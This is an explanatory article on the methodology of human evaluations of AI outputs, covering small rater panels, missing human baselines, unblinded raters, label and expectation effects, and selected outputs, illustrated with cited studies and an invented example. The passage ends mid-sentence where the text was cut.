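# Small human evaluations of AI outputs: too few raters, no human control group, unrepresentative panels

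## What a small human evaluation is and what it is used to claim

A human evaluation of AI outputs is a study in which people judge the quality of content produced by an AI system. Researchers run such studies on stories, summaries, medical advice, literature reviews and research ideas, because there is no simple way to check whether a summary is clear or a research idea is promising. Researchers who study text generation often call human judgment the "gold standard" for this reason. In most of their studies, a handful of people do the judging.

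The procedure varies little. The researchers give an AI system a set of prompts and collect its responses, each of which is called an output, or item. They recruit raters to score or compare the outputs, and all the raters in one study form its panel. A rating is one rater's score for one output. If the outputs come from more than one source, such as two AI models, or an AI model and human experts, each source is a condition. The researchers average the ratings, compare the averages if there are several conditions, and draw a conclusion.

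Raters can record their judgments in several ways. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 284 papers on systems that write longer texts, all from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Yes-or-no judgments appeared in 26% of the papers, choices between two outputs in 22%, Likert scales (a short row of graded options, often five) in 22% and other numeric scales in 21%. The format affects what the result can mean. For example, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021) point out in *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* that a choice between outputs gives only a relative result, because one output wins even if all of them are bad.

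The study *Four general‐purpose large language models* tested four AI models on 20 questions about knee replacement, producing 80 answers. Three knee surgeons, who did not know which model had written which answer, scored each one from 1 to 5 on thirteen qualities, including accuracy, clarity and potential for harm, for a total of 3,120 scores. The researchers averaged the scores over the three surgeons and then over the thirteen qualities, and claimed in the paper's title that the four models "show comparable performance".

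Most readers want to know how competent surgeons in general would rate these models' answers to such questions, rather than how three particular surgeons rated 80 of them. The target population is the whole group of raters, outputs or authors that the researchers mean their conclusion to cover, including those they did not sample.

### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory builds an AI system that writes research proposals. Five researchers from that laboratory each read the same 20 proposals and score every one from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), which yields 100 ratings. Their individual averages are:

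| Rater | Average over the 20 proposals |
|---|---|
| A | 5.0 |
| B | 5.8 |
| C | 6.1 |
| D | 4.4 |
| E | 5.7 |

The overall mean is (5.0 + 5.8 + 6.1 + 4.4 + 5.7) / 5 = 5.4. The team writes in its paper that the system produces "expert-level" proposals.

That conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first is that a repeat of the study would give a score close to 5.4. The second is that 5.4 is high compared with what human experts would have scored. The third is that other people would see the proposals the same way as these five. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true, and the arithmetic above doesn't show that any of them is true.

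### The kinds of validity

Methodologists have names for these inferences. The psychologist Donald Campbell laid the groundwork in 1957, and Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) developed it for research on teaching. The book separates internal validity (whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment) from external validity (which other people, settings and measures the finding carries over to). Shadish, Cook and Campbell's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002) uses four kinds of validity: internal, external, statistical conclusion and construct.

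Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data justify what researchers say about the numbers, including whether the mean of 5.4 is stable. Without rater C, the mean of the other four would have been about 5.2, and without rater D, 5.65. The 20 proposals are also a sample, since the system could have written thousands of others. The team in the example reports neither a confidence interval, which would quantify this kind of uncertainty, nor the study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference.

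The comparison with human work is a matter of internal validity. "Expert-level" implies a comparison with experts, yet the example has only one condition. If the same five people had also scored proposals by human experts, those might have averaged 4.6 or 6.3, and the AI system's 5.4 would look impressive in the first case and mediocre in the second. Strictly speaking, the study has no internal validity to assess, because the team varied nothing and so observed no difference to explain. The first of Campbell and Stanley's sixteen designs, the "one-shot case study", is closely related, and they class it as "pre-experimental". If the team added human-written proposals and found a difference in scores, it would still have to show that the difference came from who wrote the proposals and not, say, from their length or topic.

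External validity is whether the result would hold for other raters and other proposals. These five raters work in one laboratory, so they probably share training and tastes, and they may want the system to succeed. Reviewers at a funding agency could judge the same proposals quite differently. If all 20 proposals fall within the laboratory's specialty, the result may not hold for other topics either. Shadish and colleagues observe that most experiments are "highly local" but aim for general conclusions, and a study with five raters from one laboratory is especially local.

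Campbell and Stanley also warned that features that strengthen internal validity often weaken external validity. Human evaluations face this trade-off when raters are chosen. Five colleagues who interpret the scoring instructions the same way give a cleaner comparison of two conditions than five strangers would, but their ratings are a worse guide to what strangers would say.

Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept that the researchers name. An "expert-level" proposal might be one that is original, is feasible, would win funding, or would lead to good results ten years later. A single score from 1 to 7 doesn't show which of these the raters had in mind, and raters C and D may have had different ones in mind. The problem is widespread. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) found more than 200 different terms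 for aspects of quality in 165 papers on text generation. Studies also use the same term for different things. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) sorted the criteria in 71 studies by their definitions and found that "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies, completeness in others and clarity in others.

### How common small panels are

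The invented team of five raters is larger than is typical in language research. Among the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample that give a number, the median panel has three raters; 32% of these papers used three and 20% used two. The number of outputs ranges from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170.

The reporting is also thin. Of the papers, 23% omit the number of raters, 15% omit the number of outputs, and 29% give no information about who the raters were. Among those that do describe the raters, half used people they call domain experts, 31% used students, and 13% used the paper's own authors. Only 9% report statistical metrics, and none used a power calculation to decide how many outputs to rate. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information on a point, so these figures, if anything, overstate how much the papers report. In a trial on five papers, their coders matched the agreed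 answer on 81% of the yes-or-no items, but errors at that rate are too small to change the conclusion that few papers report statistical metrics.

The pattern is much the same in medicine, where the stakes are higher. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies to develop QUEST, guidelines that later medical evaluations, including the knee-replacement study, have adopted. The median number of raters was four in studies of patient education, three in studies of medical exams and of answers to patients' questions, and two in studies of clinical decision support, where a wrong answer can do the most damage. Most studies had 100 outputs or fewer. Researchers reported that raters were blind to the source of the outputs in 29% of the studies and did not mention blinding in 56%. The most common significance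 test, the t-test for a difference between two averages, was used in 17 of the 142 studies.

Newer medical studies still tend to use small panels. In the review by Yang and colleagues, which covers work up to July 2025, 47 of the 71 studies had five or fewer raters, and 22 of those had one or two. In 51 of the 71, every rater was a clinician from the same specialty. The limitation the studies reported most often was the subjectivity of human judgment, followed in clinical studies by having too few raters.

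Small panels were already normal before the current generation of AI models. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar looked at 23 papers from 2020 on systems that write poems, jokes, stories and other creative text. Some used large panels of lay people, in one case 154, but expert panels typically had two to four raters. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam wrote that the results of human evaluations vary widely, and that researchers document them so poorly that others can seldom replicate them.

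The panel's job has clearly changed. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, the share with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. The share using AI judges, meaning AI models that score outputs in place of people, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their AI judge against human ratings.

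Where such a check exists, it may rely on a very small panel. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained an AI system to write research proposals, much like the one in the invented example. AI judges compared hundreds of its proposals with reference proposals for impact and originality. Two people rated a subset, and the impact judge agreed with them 76.7% of the time and the originality judge 72.4%. For *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written literature surveys, two doctoral students and one experienced researcher scored 40 surveys with the same rubric as the AI judges. The paper offers the close agreement among all of them as proof that the evaluation is reliable. In both cases, the reader's trust in many automatic scores depends on two or three people, and any peculiarity in their judgment affects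 the standard used to check the AI judges.

### Why researchers use small panels

These evaluations are small mainly because expert time is expensive. Suppose a careful reading of one research proposal takes half an hour. The five researchers in the example then spend ten hours each reading twenty proposals, or fifty hours in total, and adding twenty human-written proposals for comparison would double that. Few laboratories can ask outside specialists to do that much work unpaid. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, writes that researchers turn to AI judges because human evaluation is costly and hard to scale, and that they have very little guidance on how much human rating to keep.

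Qualified raters can be scarce as well as expensive. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* evaluated AI advice on bone stress injuries. The researchers wanted raters who treat athletes with these injuries in specialised settings and have at least 15 years of experience. They found five, from several professions, and finding fifty may not have been realistic. Tam and colleagues suspect that the same shortage explains the tiny panels in clinical decision support. They also found that studies with more raters tended to have fewer outputs, as one would expect if researchers can get only a limited total amount of reading done.

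Larger expert panels are possible when the task is short and the organisers have good local contacts. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, a project in and around Ghent, 31 clinicians from three hospitals and two associations of general practitioners each rated 30 AI-written summaries. Only two of the 33 clinicians recruited dropped out, one because of login trouble and one for lack of time.

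Cost can justify a panel of three, but it doesn't justify leaving out who the raters were or how uncertain their average rating is, because reporting that takes a few lines and no extra expert time. Habit also seems to influence panel size, since Mei and colleagues found strong conventions about the number of raters and no consistent reasoning behind them.

Many small evaluations are also pilots, which are a legitimate use of a small panel. A few colleagues can find out in an afternoon whether the scoring instructions make sense, whether the system invents its references, and whether the latest version is obviously worse than the one before. Mei and colleagues accept that a team which revises its model every few days may reasonably put speed ahead of full documentation, provided it is open about the trade-off. The five researchers in the example could have written, with full support from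 their data, that their own group liked the proposals, with an average of 5.4 out of 7, and that a proper test with outside raters and human-written proposals was worth the money.

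## What a score means without a human-written comparison

The average of 5.4 in the invented example seems good mainly because it is closer to 7 than to 1. The same raters might have given human proposals an average of 4.5 or 6.2. Their 100 ratings of the AI proposals would be the same either way, so the team can't tell from them which is true.

A human control condition supplies the missing number. It consists of human-made outputs for the same task, which the same raters score in the same way as the AI outputs. AI researchers often call it a human baseline. To see why it helps, suppose that an average score is the sum of three things:

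average score = quality of the outputs + leniency of the raters + ease of the task

A team with only AI outputs knows the total and none of the parts. A 5.4 can come from excellent proposals and strict raters, or from ordinary proposals and generous ones. If the same raters also score human work on the same task, leniency and ease are the same in both averages and drop out when the team subtracts one from the other:

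AI average − human average = AI quality − human quality

When raters give nearly everything a 6 or a 7, even a large difference between the AI and human text barely shows in the scores. Subtracting one average from the other also works only if raters are equally lenient with both sources, so they shouldn't know which is which.

### Why the number has no fixed meaning

Leniency varies a lot even within the invented panel. Rater C gave the 20 proposals an average of 6.1 and rater D gave them 4.4. Both read the same proposals, so the 1.7-point gap comes from the raters. A team that happened to recruit five people like rater D would have reported 4.4 for the same system.

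The instructions define 1 as the worst and 7 as the best, without saying the worst or best of what. One rater may be thinking of proposals that won funding, and another of drafts by first-year students. Researchers can anchor a scale by describing what each number means. This probably brings raters' scores closer together, but it doesn't establish what score a competent human would get.

Some tasks are also harder than others, for people as well as for AI models. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models understand industrial machines, had a human expert answer 60 of its questions. The expert scored above 0.96 out of 1 on the first two levels of difficulty, where the best AI model reached about 0.7. On the third level the expert scored only 0.625, and at least one model did better. Without the expert's scores, a low score on the third level would look like a weakness of the model,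 when the questions may simply be hard. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one expert and ten third-level questions, but it is enough to change how a reader should interpret the models' scores.

### The one-shot case study

Campbell and Stanley described the one-shot case study, in which researchers apply a treatment to one group and then observe that group once. They wrote that such studies are "of almost no scientific value" because all evidence involves a comparison. Readers who have only one group will still compare it with something, usually other cases they happen to remember. A rater in the invented example who thinks "this is as good as what my colleagues write" is comparing AI proposals they have read carefully with colleagues' proposals they only vaguely remember.

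Their advice was to halve the observations and use the effort saved to study a comparison case just as carefully. The invented team would then read ten AI proposals and ten human ones, still in fifty hours. The difference between two groups of ten is about twice as uncertain as an average over twenty, but it would give the team at least an uncertain answer to the question it was asking.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates descriptive claims, which cover only what happened in one sample, from comparative claims, which need an explicitly defined comparator. For example, "Our raters gave the proposals 5.4" is descriptive, while "The proposals are expert-level" is comparative. The guidelines also warn that some researchers use "baseline" to mean a separate control group, while others use it to mean an earlier measurement of the same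 people, which can't replace a control group.

An evaluation with no human control group can borrow a human score from an earlier study, but the two studies may differ in other ways that affect the score. Campbell and Stanley thought published norms were almost useless as a control group for this reason. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, takes most of its human scores from published research and documents the differences task by task. For a visual recognition task, it describes its own images as probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would therefore probably beat the borrowed score, so comparing the AI agents with it probably makes them look better than they should. The team plans to run its own human tests on all ten tasks.

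### A controlled comparison of research ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the comparison that the invented team skipped. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, they tested whether an AI system could produce research ideas as good as those of experts in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

For the human condition, 49 researchers from 26 institutions, mostly doctoral students, each wrote one proposal. All had published at least one paper at a major AI venue. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, and those who wrote the five best-rated ideas got a further $1,000.

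The AI system used the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. It then ranked these by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked ideas formed one AI condition. For another, Si picked the best ideas from the system's output by hand, to estimate how well the system could do if a better judge chose the ideas.

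The researchers then tried to remove every difference between the conditions except who had the idea:

- **Topic.** They fixed seven topics, such as factuality, coding and safety. Each human writer chose one, and the system then produced an idea on the same topic. Otherwise the study might have measured only whether AI models prefer safer topics than people do.
- **Format.** Humans and the AI system filled in the same template, with fields for the problem, the motivation, the proposed method, an experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan.
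- **Style.** An AI model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

They did not match length. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and raters may have rewarded the extra detail.

The panel had 79 raters, 24 of whom had also written an idea, although nobody rated their own. They produced 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each. Every idea got two to four reviews, and every rater saw both human and AI ideas. The ratings ran from 1 to 10, with written definitions for the scale. The averages were as follows, with a dagger (†) where the difference from the human ideas was statistically significant when the researchers counted each review as one data point:

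| Criterion | Human experts | AI system | AI system, ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64† | 5.81† |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19† | 5.46† |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34† |

The AI system's lead in novelty was significant in all three analyses, which treated each review, each idea or each rater as an independent data point. Its lead in excitement was significant in two of the three. On feasibility, expected effectiveness and the overall score, the ideas that the system ranked highest did not differ significantly from the human ones. This doesn't prove that they were equal, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to settle whether the AI ideas were less feasible.

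The AI scores alone would have been misleading. The AI ideas scored 4.85 out of 10 overall, which sounds poor, but the experts' own ideas scored 4.68. A score of 5.64 is clearly above the experts' level for novelty, but would have been clearly below it for feasibility. Even though the raters had definitions to work from, the experts' ideas scored 4.55 on one criterion and 6.61 on another, and nobody could have guessed those levels from the scale.

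Several generations of stronger models have appeared since June 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. The same design would work with newer models, but it is expensive. At the rates in the paper, fees and prizes for the human writers came to about $19,700, compared with $7,450 for all the reviews. Reviewers rated only written ideas, and the researchers planned a follow-up in which other researchers would carry them out.

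### When the human side of the comparison is weak

The human ideas in this study were probably not the best the writers could do. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 writers said they had come up with their idea on the spot, and the other 12 already had theirs before the study. On average, the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. This is a self-assessment from memory, but it suggests, as Si and colleagues conclude, that the human ideas were middling. Raters saw more novelty in the AI ideas than in what early-career researchers come up with in a few hours for a fee.

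The AI system also picked its best from about 200 ideas per topic, while each person submitted one. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two random draws lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Averaged by idea, the novelty scores of the human proposals had a mean of 4.86 and a standard deviation of 1.26. If every writer had submitted two ideas and a perfect judge had kept the more novel one, the human average could have risen by up to roughly 0.7, to about 5.6, close to the AI system's 5.62 on the same basis. The real gain would be smaller, since part of the spread comes from disagreement between raters and no judge is perfect. Even so, having each writer submit two ideas could remove much of the AI system's lead.

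Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on the claim. AI systems can produce hundreds of ideas cheaply, and for a laboratory that needs an idea by next week, people working to a short deadline are the right control. A claim that AI ideas are more novel than those experts spend a year on would need a different control.

The conditions under which people take a test can matter as much as who they are. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of viewing conditions using 960 questions about pictures from ten existing tests. The picture stayed on screen either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person liked, and the question came either before or after it. People answered 66.9% of questions correctly when they saw the picture briefly and then got the question, and 81.0% when they got the question first and had unlimited time. On one of the ten tests, the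 gap was 24.4 points. Of the 20 AI models in the study, 13 beat the people who saw the picture briefly before the question, and 6 beat the people who had the question first and unlimited time.

The largest gaps overstate what happens in practice, because no one would consider an 80-millisecond glimpse a fair test of human ability. But more ordinary choices also changed the scores. People with unlimited time scored 5.2 points higher if they saw the question first. On a subset of the questions, restoring the original answer options, up to five instead of two, lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points, partly because lucky guesses became rarer.

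Readers usually can't check for such effects. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced such tests and found that 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, 28 omitted the number of people, and only one stated a time limit. For V*, which tests fine detail in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%. In the *HumanVQA* experiment, people reached 60.6% at best on a sample of the same questions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the answer options differed and small details may have been invisible on the participants' screens. Still, the choice of figure would determine whether an AI model that scored 80% appeared far worse or far better than humans.

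For written work, the equivalent conditions are the time, instructions, sources and pay that the human writers get. Si and colleagues reported these, so readers can see how weak their human comparison might be.

### Which control to choose

Shadish and colleagues write that the question in choosing a control group is always "Control for what?" In drug trials, for example, control patients may get an inert pill from the same medical staff, so that only the active ingredient differs. The study of research ideas similarly used a shared template and style to separate each idea from its presentation. When evaluating AI outputs, the comparison work also has to come from a source that suits the claim.

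| Control | What the team can claim if the AI system scores higher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Typical professional | It does better than an ordinary practitioner | The answer depends on who counts as a practitioner |
| Best expert attempt | It does better than the strongest person in the study | The "best" of two or three people may be far from the best in the field |
| Deliberately naive output | It does better than no skill at all | Nearly any working system will pass |
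| Earlier AI system | It is an improvement | Both systems may be poor |

There is no single human level to aim at. For general mental abilities, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that human baselines can create the impression of a standard human ability. An average over people of all ages and states of health, for instance, includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so it is easier for an AI system to match than an average over healthy, educated adults. Hardly anyone would use the general public as the baseline for research proposals, but "expert" can still mean a second-year doctoral student or the head of a department.

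Comparing AI with typical rather than top human performers can change the conclusion. The data-science competition in *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) had 29 human teams. Three AI agents would have finished 9th, 10th and 11th, so it is accurate to say either that AI beat most teams or that it couldn't match the top ones.

A median human score depends on who is counted. For each environment in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test of AI agents in interactive environments, the developers test ten members of the public. They rank those who complete a level by the number of actions they took, and use a middle finisher as the human score so that one unusually good player can't distort it. Because the ranking leaves out people who fail the level, the human score on a hard level is a higher standard than the median of all ten.

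Researchers can also use several controls at once. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models design machine-learning experiments on eight research tasks. A computer program scored the results, so the study had no raters, but its controls would suit a rating study too. The researchers recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, and gave them the same computing budget as the models. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The researchers also built a deliberately weak solution to each task. The two baselines fix the ends of a scale:

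rescaled score = (AI score − naive score) / (expert score − naive score)

A score of 0 means no better than the naive solution, and 1 means as good as the best expert. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.31). It also had the best results of any model on the study's main measure, which compares how much computing time the experts and the model need to reach the same score. On that measure, it was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

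The same formula works for ratings if the steps on the rating scale are roughly equal. Suppose the invented panel had also scored generic proposals that anyone could write in ten minutes, and had given them 3.0. If the human experts' proposals averaged 4.5, the AI system's rescaled score would be (5.4 − 3.0) / (4.5 − 3.0) = 1.6. If they averaged 6.2, it would be 0.75. The generic proposals also help check the raters. If the panel had given them 5.2, the team would have learned that the raters weren't trying to tell good proposals from generic ones, or couldn't.

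The expert baseline in *TasteVal* is the best of, on average, three attempts per task, so it is stronger than a typical expert and probably weaker than the best specialist in the world. Jaffe and Sherburn also note that an average run cost $9,123 for a human and $282 for Opus 5.5, and that the models might do better with the same budget as the humans. For weak models, they use earlier AI models as reference points. The main measure can't distinguish between two models that both fall below the experts' first attempt, but it can when they are compared with GPT-4.

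A study of fiction shows how far the conclusion can depend on the control. Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, a study from City St George's, University of London, had 58 readers rank four endings to each of 25 short Japanese stories. The readers had backgrounds in creative writing or Japanese literature and didn't know the source of any ending. Professional or amateur authors had written the first half of each story. In July and August 2024, readers compared the author's own ending with one that ChatGPT-4 wrote from the first half alone, one that it wrote from detailed instructions, and one that came from the author and ChatGPT-4 working together. An ending earned 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last, and each reader's points were added up over all the stories:

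| Ending | Average total |
|---|---|
| Author and ChatGPT-4 together | 145.0 |
| Author alone | 139.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 with detailed instructions | 134.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 from the first half alone | 130.7 |

Only the top and bottom rows differed clearly in the statistics. The authors' own endings were marginally ahead of those that ChatGPT-4 wrote without instructions, and statistically indistinguishable from the other two kinds. A study that compared the authors with the uninstructed AI might have reported that human writers still had an edge, but that edge would have disappeared if the AI had been given detailed instructions. If the researchers had left out the authors' own endings, they would have found that human editing improves AI fiction but missed that the edited endings were not reliably better than what the authors wrote alone.

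The scores are relative because the readers ranked the endings. Each story's endings share 22 points however good or bad they are, so the four totals always average 137.5. The human endings' average of 139.6 would change if Asano and Bastos replaced one of the other endings with a better or worse one. That average also doesn't show how much readers disagreed about the human endings, which received some of the highest totals in the study and some very low ones.

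### When a study can do without a human control

Some claims don't need a comparison with human outputs. The clearest cases have an absolute criterion, a standard that comes from outside the study. An AI answer about knee surgery that recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller is dangerous, even if surgeons make the same mistake. A proposal that cites a nonexistent paper contains a false reference, whatever human proposals look like. A team can count such errors and report, say, 3 in 80 answers. Rater leniency matters much less here because a second person can check every case.

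This exemption doesn't cover accuracy ratings from 1 to 5, which aren't counts of errors and have all the same problems with leniency. The surgeons in the knee-replacement study rated both accuracy and potential for harm this way. Even a proper count measures only how often the AI makes errors, not how it compares with people. A hospital deciding whether 3 dangerous answers in 80 are too many will want to know how often its own staff give dangerous answers. Human outputs can also show how reliable the counting is. If raters flag errors in 10% of the AI answers, and also in 8% of answers that specialists wrote and double-checked, many of the flags are probably differences of opinion.

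Safety thresholds are a special case because a human comparison may be illegal or dangerous to run when AI developers test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, allows developers to leave out the human baseline if they explain why it would be infeasible or uninformative. It then calls for another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgment of experts, and for an account of how the developers obtained any expert judgment. Requiring a reference point seems right, because whoever decided that a model becomes worrying at 60% rather than 80% must have had some idea of what a person with that score could do.

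Teams that only want to rank AI systems can also skip the human condition. If the same raters score two systems on the same prompts, rater leniency and prompt ease cancel out, just as they do between an AI system and a human. This is enough for a team choosing between two versions of its own model, but it doesn't show how good the winner is. Shadish and colleagues similarly point out that two treatments with equal results may be equally effective or equally ineffective if neither has already been shown to beat no treatment. The four AI models in the knee-replacement study may well have been comparable with one another, but a patient would want to know how they compare with a surgeon.

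The systems also have to be in the same study. If the invented team compared its 5.4 with a 5.0 that another laboratory had reported for an older system, the raters and probably the topics would be different, so their effects on the scores would not cancel out. For the same reason, Campbell and Stanley called it hopeless to justify a one-group study as a benchmark for later ones. If the older system is still available, the team can have it write 20 new proposals and give them to the team's own five raters, which would add fifty hours of reading.

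## Unblinded raters, selected outputs and errors in running the study

A human control condition corrects for lenient raters only if they treat AI and human work alike. Suppose the invented team adds 20 human-written proposals to its study. The raters may know which proposals their own system wrote, the team may show them only the system's best work, or a script may load the wrong files. In each case, the difference between the average AI and human ratings reflects more than the quality of the proposals.

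### Labels on identical text

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured how much authorship labels change people's judgments of the same text. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, Raymond Queneau's 1947 book, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. 556 people each judged five pairs, choosing the version that better matched the style. One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw swapped labels.

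| Labels | Share of choices that went to the GPT-4 version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| True | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Readers slightly preferred the AI versions when the texts had no labels, but that preference disappeared when the texts had true labels. The same AI versions scored 13.7 points higher with swapped labels than with true ones.

Some of this effect may come from the prestige of a famous writer, because the labels named Queneau and GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plainer labels and got a similar effect, but only with AI judges. The AI judges were more biased than the people. They chose the GPT-4 version 29.8% of the time with true labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. A team that replaces its raters with AI judges therefore still has to hide the source.

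Other experiments have found no label effect. In *Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered experiment with about 250 readers, short stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, with no statistically significant differences. But the study can't rule out a moderate penalty for the AI label. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the human-label average minus the AI-label average is roughly −0.2 to 0.6.

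*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites earlier results that conflict in the same way. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2019 that people trusted human-written text less when it carried an "AI-assisted" label, while Li and Yang found no significant label effect in 2024. The LinkedIn paper recommends separating studies of how good AI text is, which should leave the labels off, from studies of how readers react to disclosure, which need them.

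The size of the effect seems to depend on the text, the readers and the wording of the label, so a team can't subtract a standard correction afterwards.

### Expectations about a system

What raters have heard about a system can also bias them. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six AI models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first saw a page that introduced the model with a name, a release year and capability scores. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model than the one they had for another third (the "oversold" group), and described a weaker one for the rest ("undersold"). Everyone rated the model before and after working with it on an image, a job application message and some humorous acronyms.

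Before typing anything, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and the undersold group rated theirs at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close, even though the design gave the oversold group worse models. Two thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family, while two thirds of the undersold group used the strongest.

Quality scores for the finished work rose with the model's true capability and didn't differ reliably with how the model was described. How well people did failed to predict how their opinion of the model changed, but whether the model had met their expectations was a good predictor. The quality scores are the weak point, because GPT-5 awarded them and they correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.3, although the human raters agreed with one another no better than that.

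These participants were using a chatbot rather than scoring finished outputs. Still, the members of the invented panel work in the laboratory that built the system, so they have much stronger expectations than a stranger who has read one web page. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or, failing that, measuring raters' expectations so that the analysis can account for them.

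A paper's own authors have the strongest expectations, and Mei and colleagues found that they often serve as raters. They are also hard to blind, because someone who has read hundreds of a system's outputs while building it will probably recognise its phrasing without a label.

### Checking whether blinding worked

Blinding means keeping raters from knowing which condition an output comes from. Even without labels, raters may recognize AI outputs by their length, headings, bullet points or typical AI phrases, and a rater who suspects AI may react as if the output were labeled. A blinding check asks raters where they think each output came from. If the blinding worked, they should answer "AI" about as often for human outputs as for AI ones.

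The check came out well in Si and colleagues' study of research ideas but badly in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models propose the kind of research that people go on to publish. Eleven experienced reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half real papers from 2026. Each document had a title, an abstract and a structured summary in the same template, and received two reviews. The last question asked whether the document was a real paper or AI-generated, with an option for reviewers who could not tell.

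Reviewers answered "AI-generated" in 86% of the reviews of AI proposals and 39% of the reviews of human papers. About 69% of their "AI" answers were therefore correct, where guessing would have given 50%. (Some of the others may have been partly right, since researchers write some 2026 papers with AI help.)

How much could this have distorted the scores? Suppose that suspecting AI lowers a reviewer's score by a fixed amount. Reviewers suspected AI proposals 47 percentage points more often than human papers, so

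unfair gap = 0.47 × penalty for suspected AI

On a scale from 0 to 100, the human papers averaged 49.5 overall and the AI proposals 38.5. Suspicion of AI authorship could explain that whole 11-point gap only if it lowered scores by about 23 points, which is large but not absurd. On expected success, the gap was 20 points, so suspicion would have to lower scores by about 43 points, nearly two steps on the reviewers' five-point scale. Suspicion alone probably doesn't explain that. Reviewers also scored the proposals of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, above the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, even though they took those proposals for AI in 87.5% of reviews.

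Reviewers' guesses about the source of a proposal are hard to interpret, because a reviewer may guess "AI" because the proposal is weak. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, found that people who see no labels tend to attribute the works they like to humans, whatever their real source. Comparing only the documents that reviewers misidentified therefore doesn't solve the problem, since the AI proposals that passed for real papers would mostly be the better ones, and the papers mistaken for AI would mostly be the worse ones. To find out whether believing a document is AI-generated lowers its score or low quality creates that belief, researchers have to assign either the belief or the quality at random, as Haverals and Martin did with their labels.

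### Length and format

Differences in length and format can bias a comparison even if no rater thinks about AI. *Perceived Trust and Transparency* warns that when an AI model adds unverified material to a post, readers may find the post more credible because they can't see where the material came from. Raters could similarly favor a longer research proposal because its experiment plan sounds thorough.

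Raters can also prefer shorter texts. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans*, Popp, Keck and colleagues found that raters preferred other models' concise answers to GPT-4's wordy ones. A team can't safely assume whether length will help or hurt a text's ratings, so it is better to set the same length limit for both conditions.

However, making the outputs uniform can remove part of what raters should judge. If doctors will see an AI system's answers with clear headings and lists, raters who see plain paragraphs are judging something that no doctor will use. The invented team wants to know whether its system has good research ideas, so it can safely remove the formatting.

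### Selected outputs

If a team generates ten proposals on each topic and shows the panel the best one, the panel is rating the selector as well as the system. With scores that follow a bell curve, the effect is easy to estimate:

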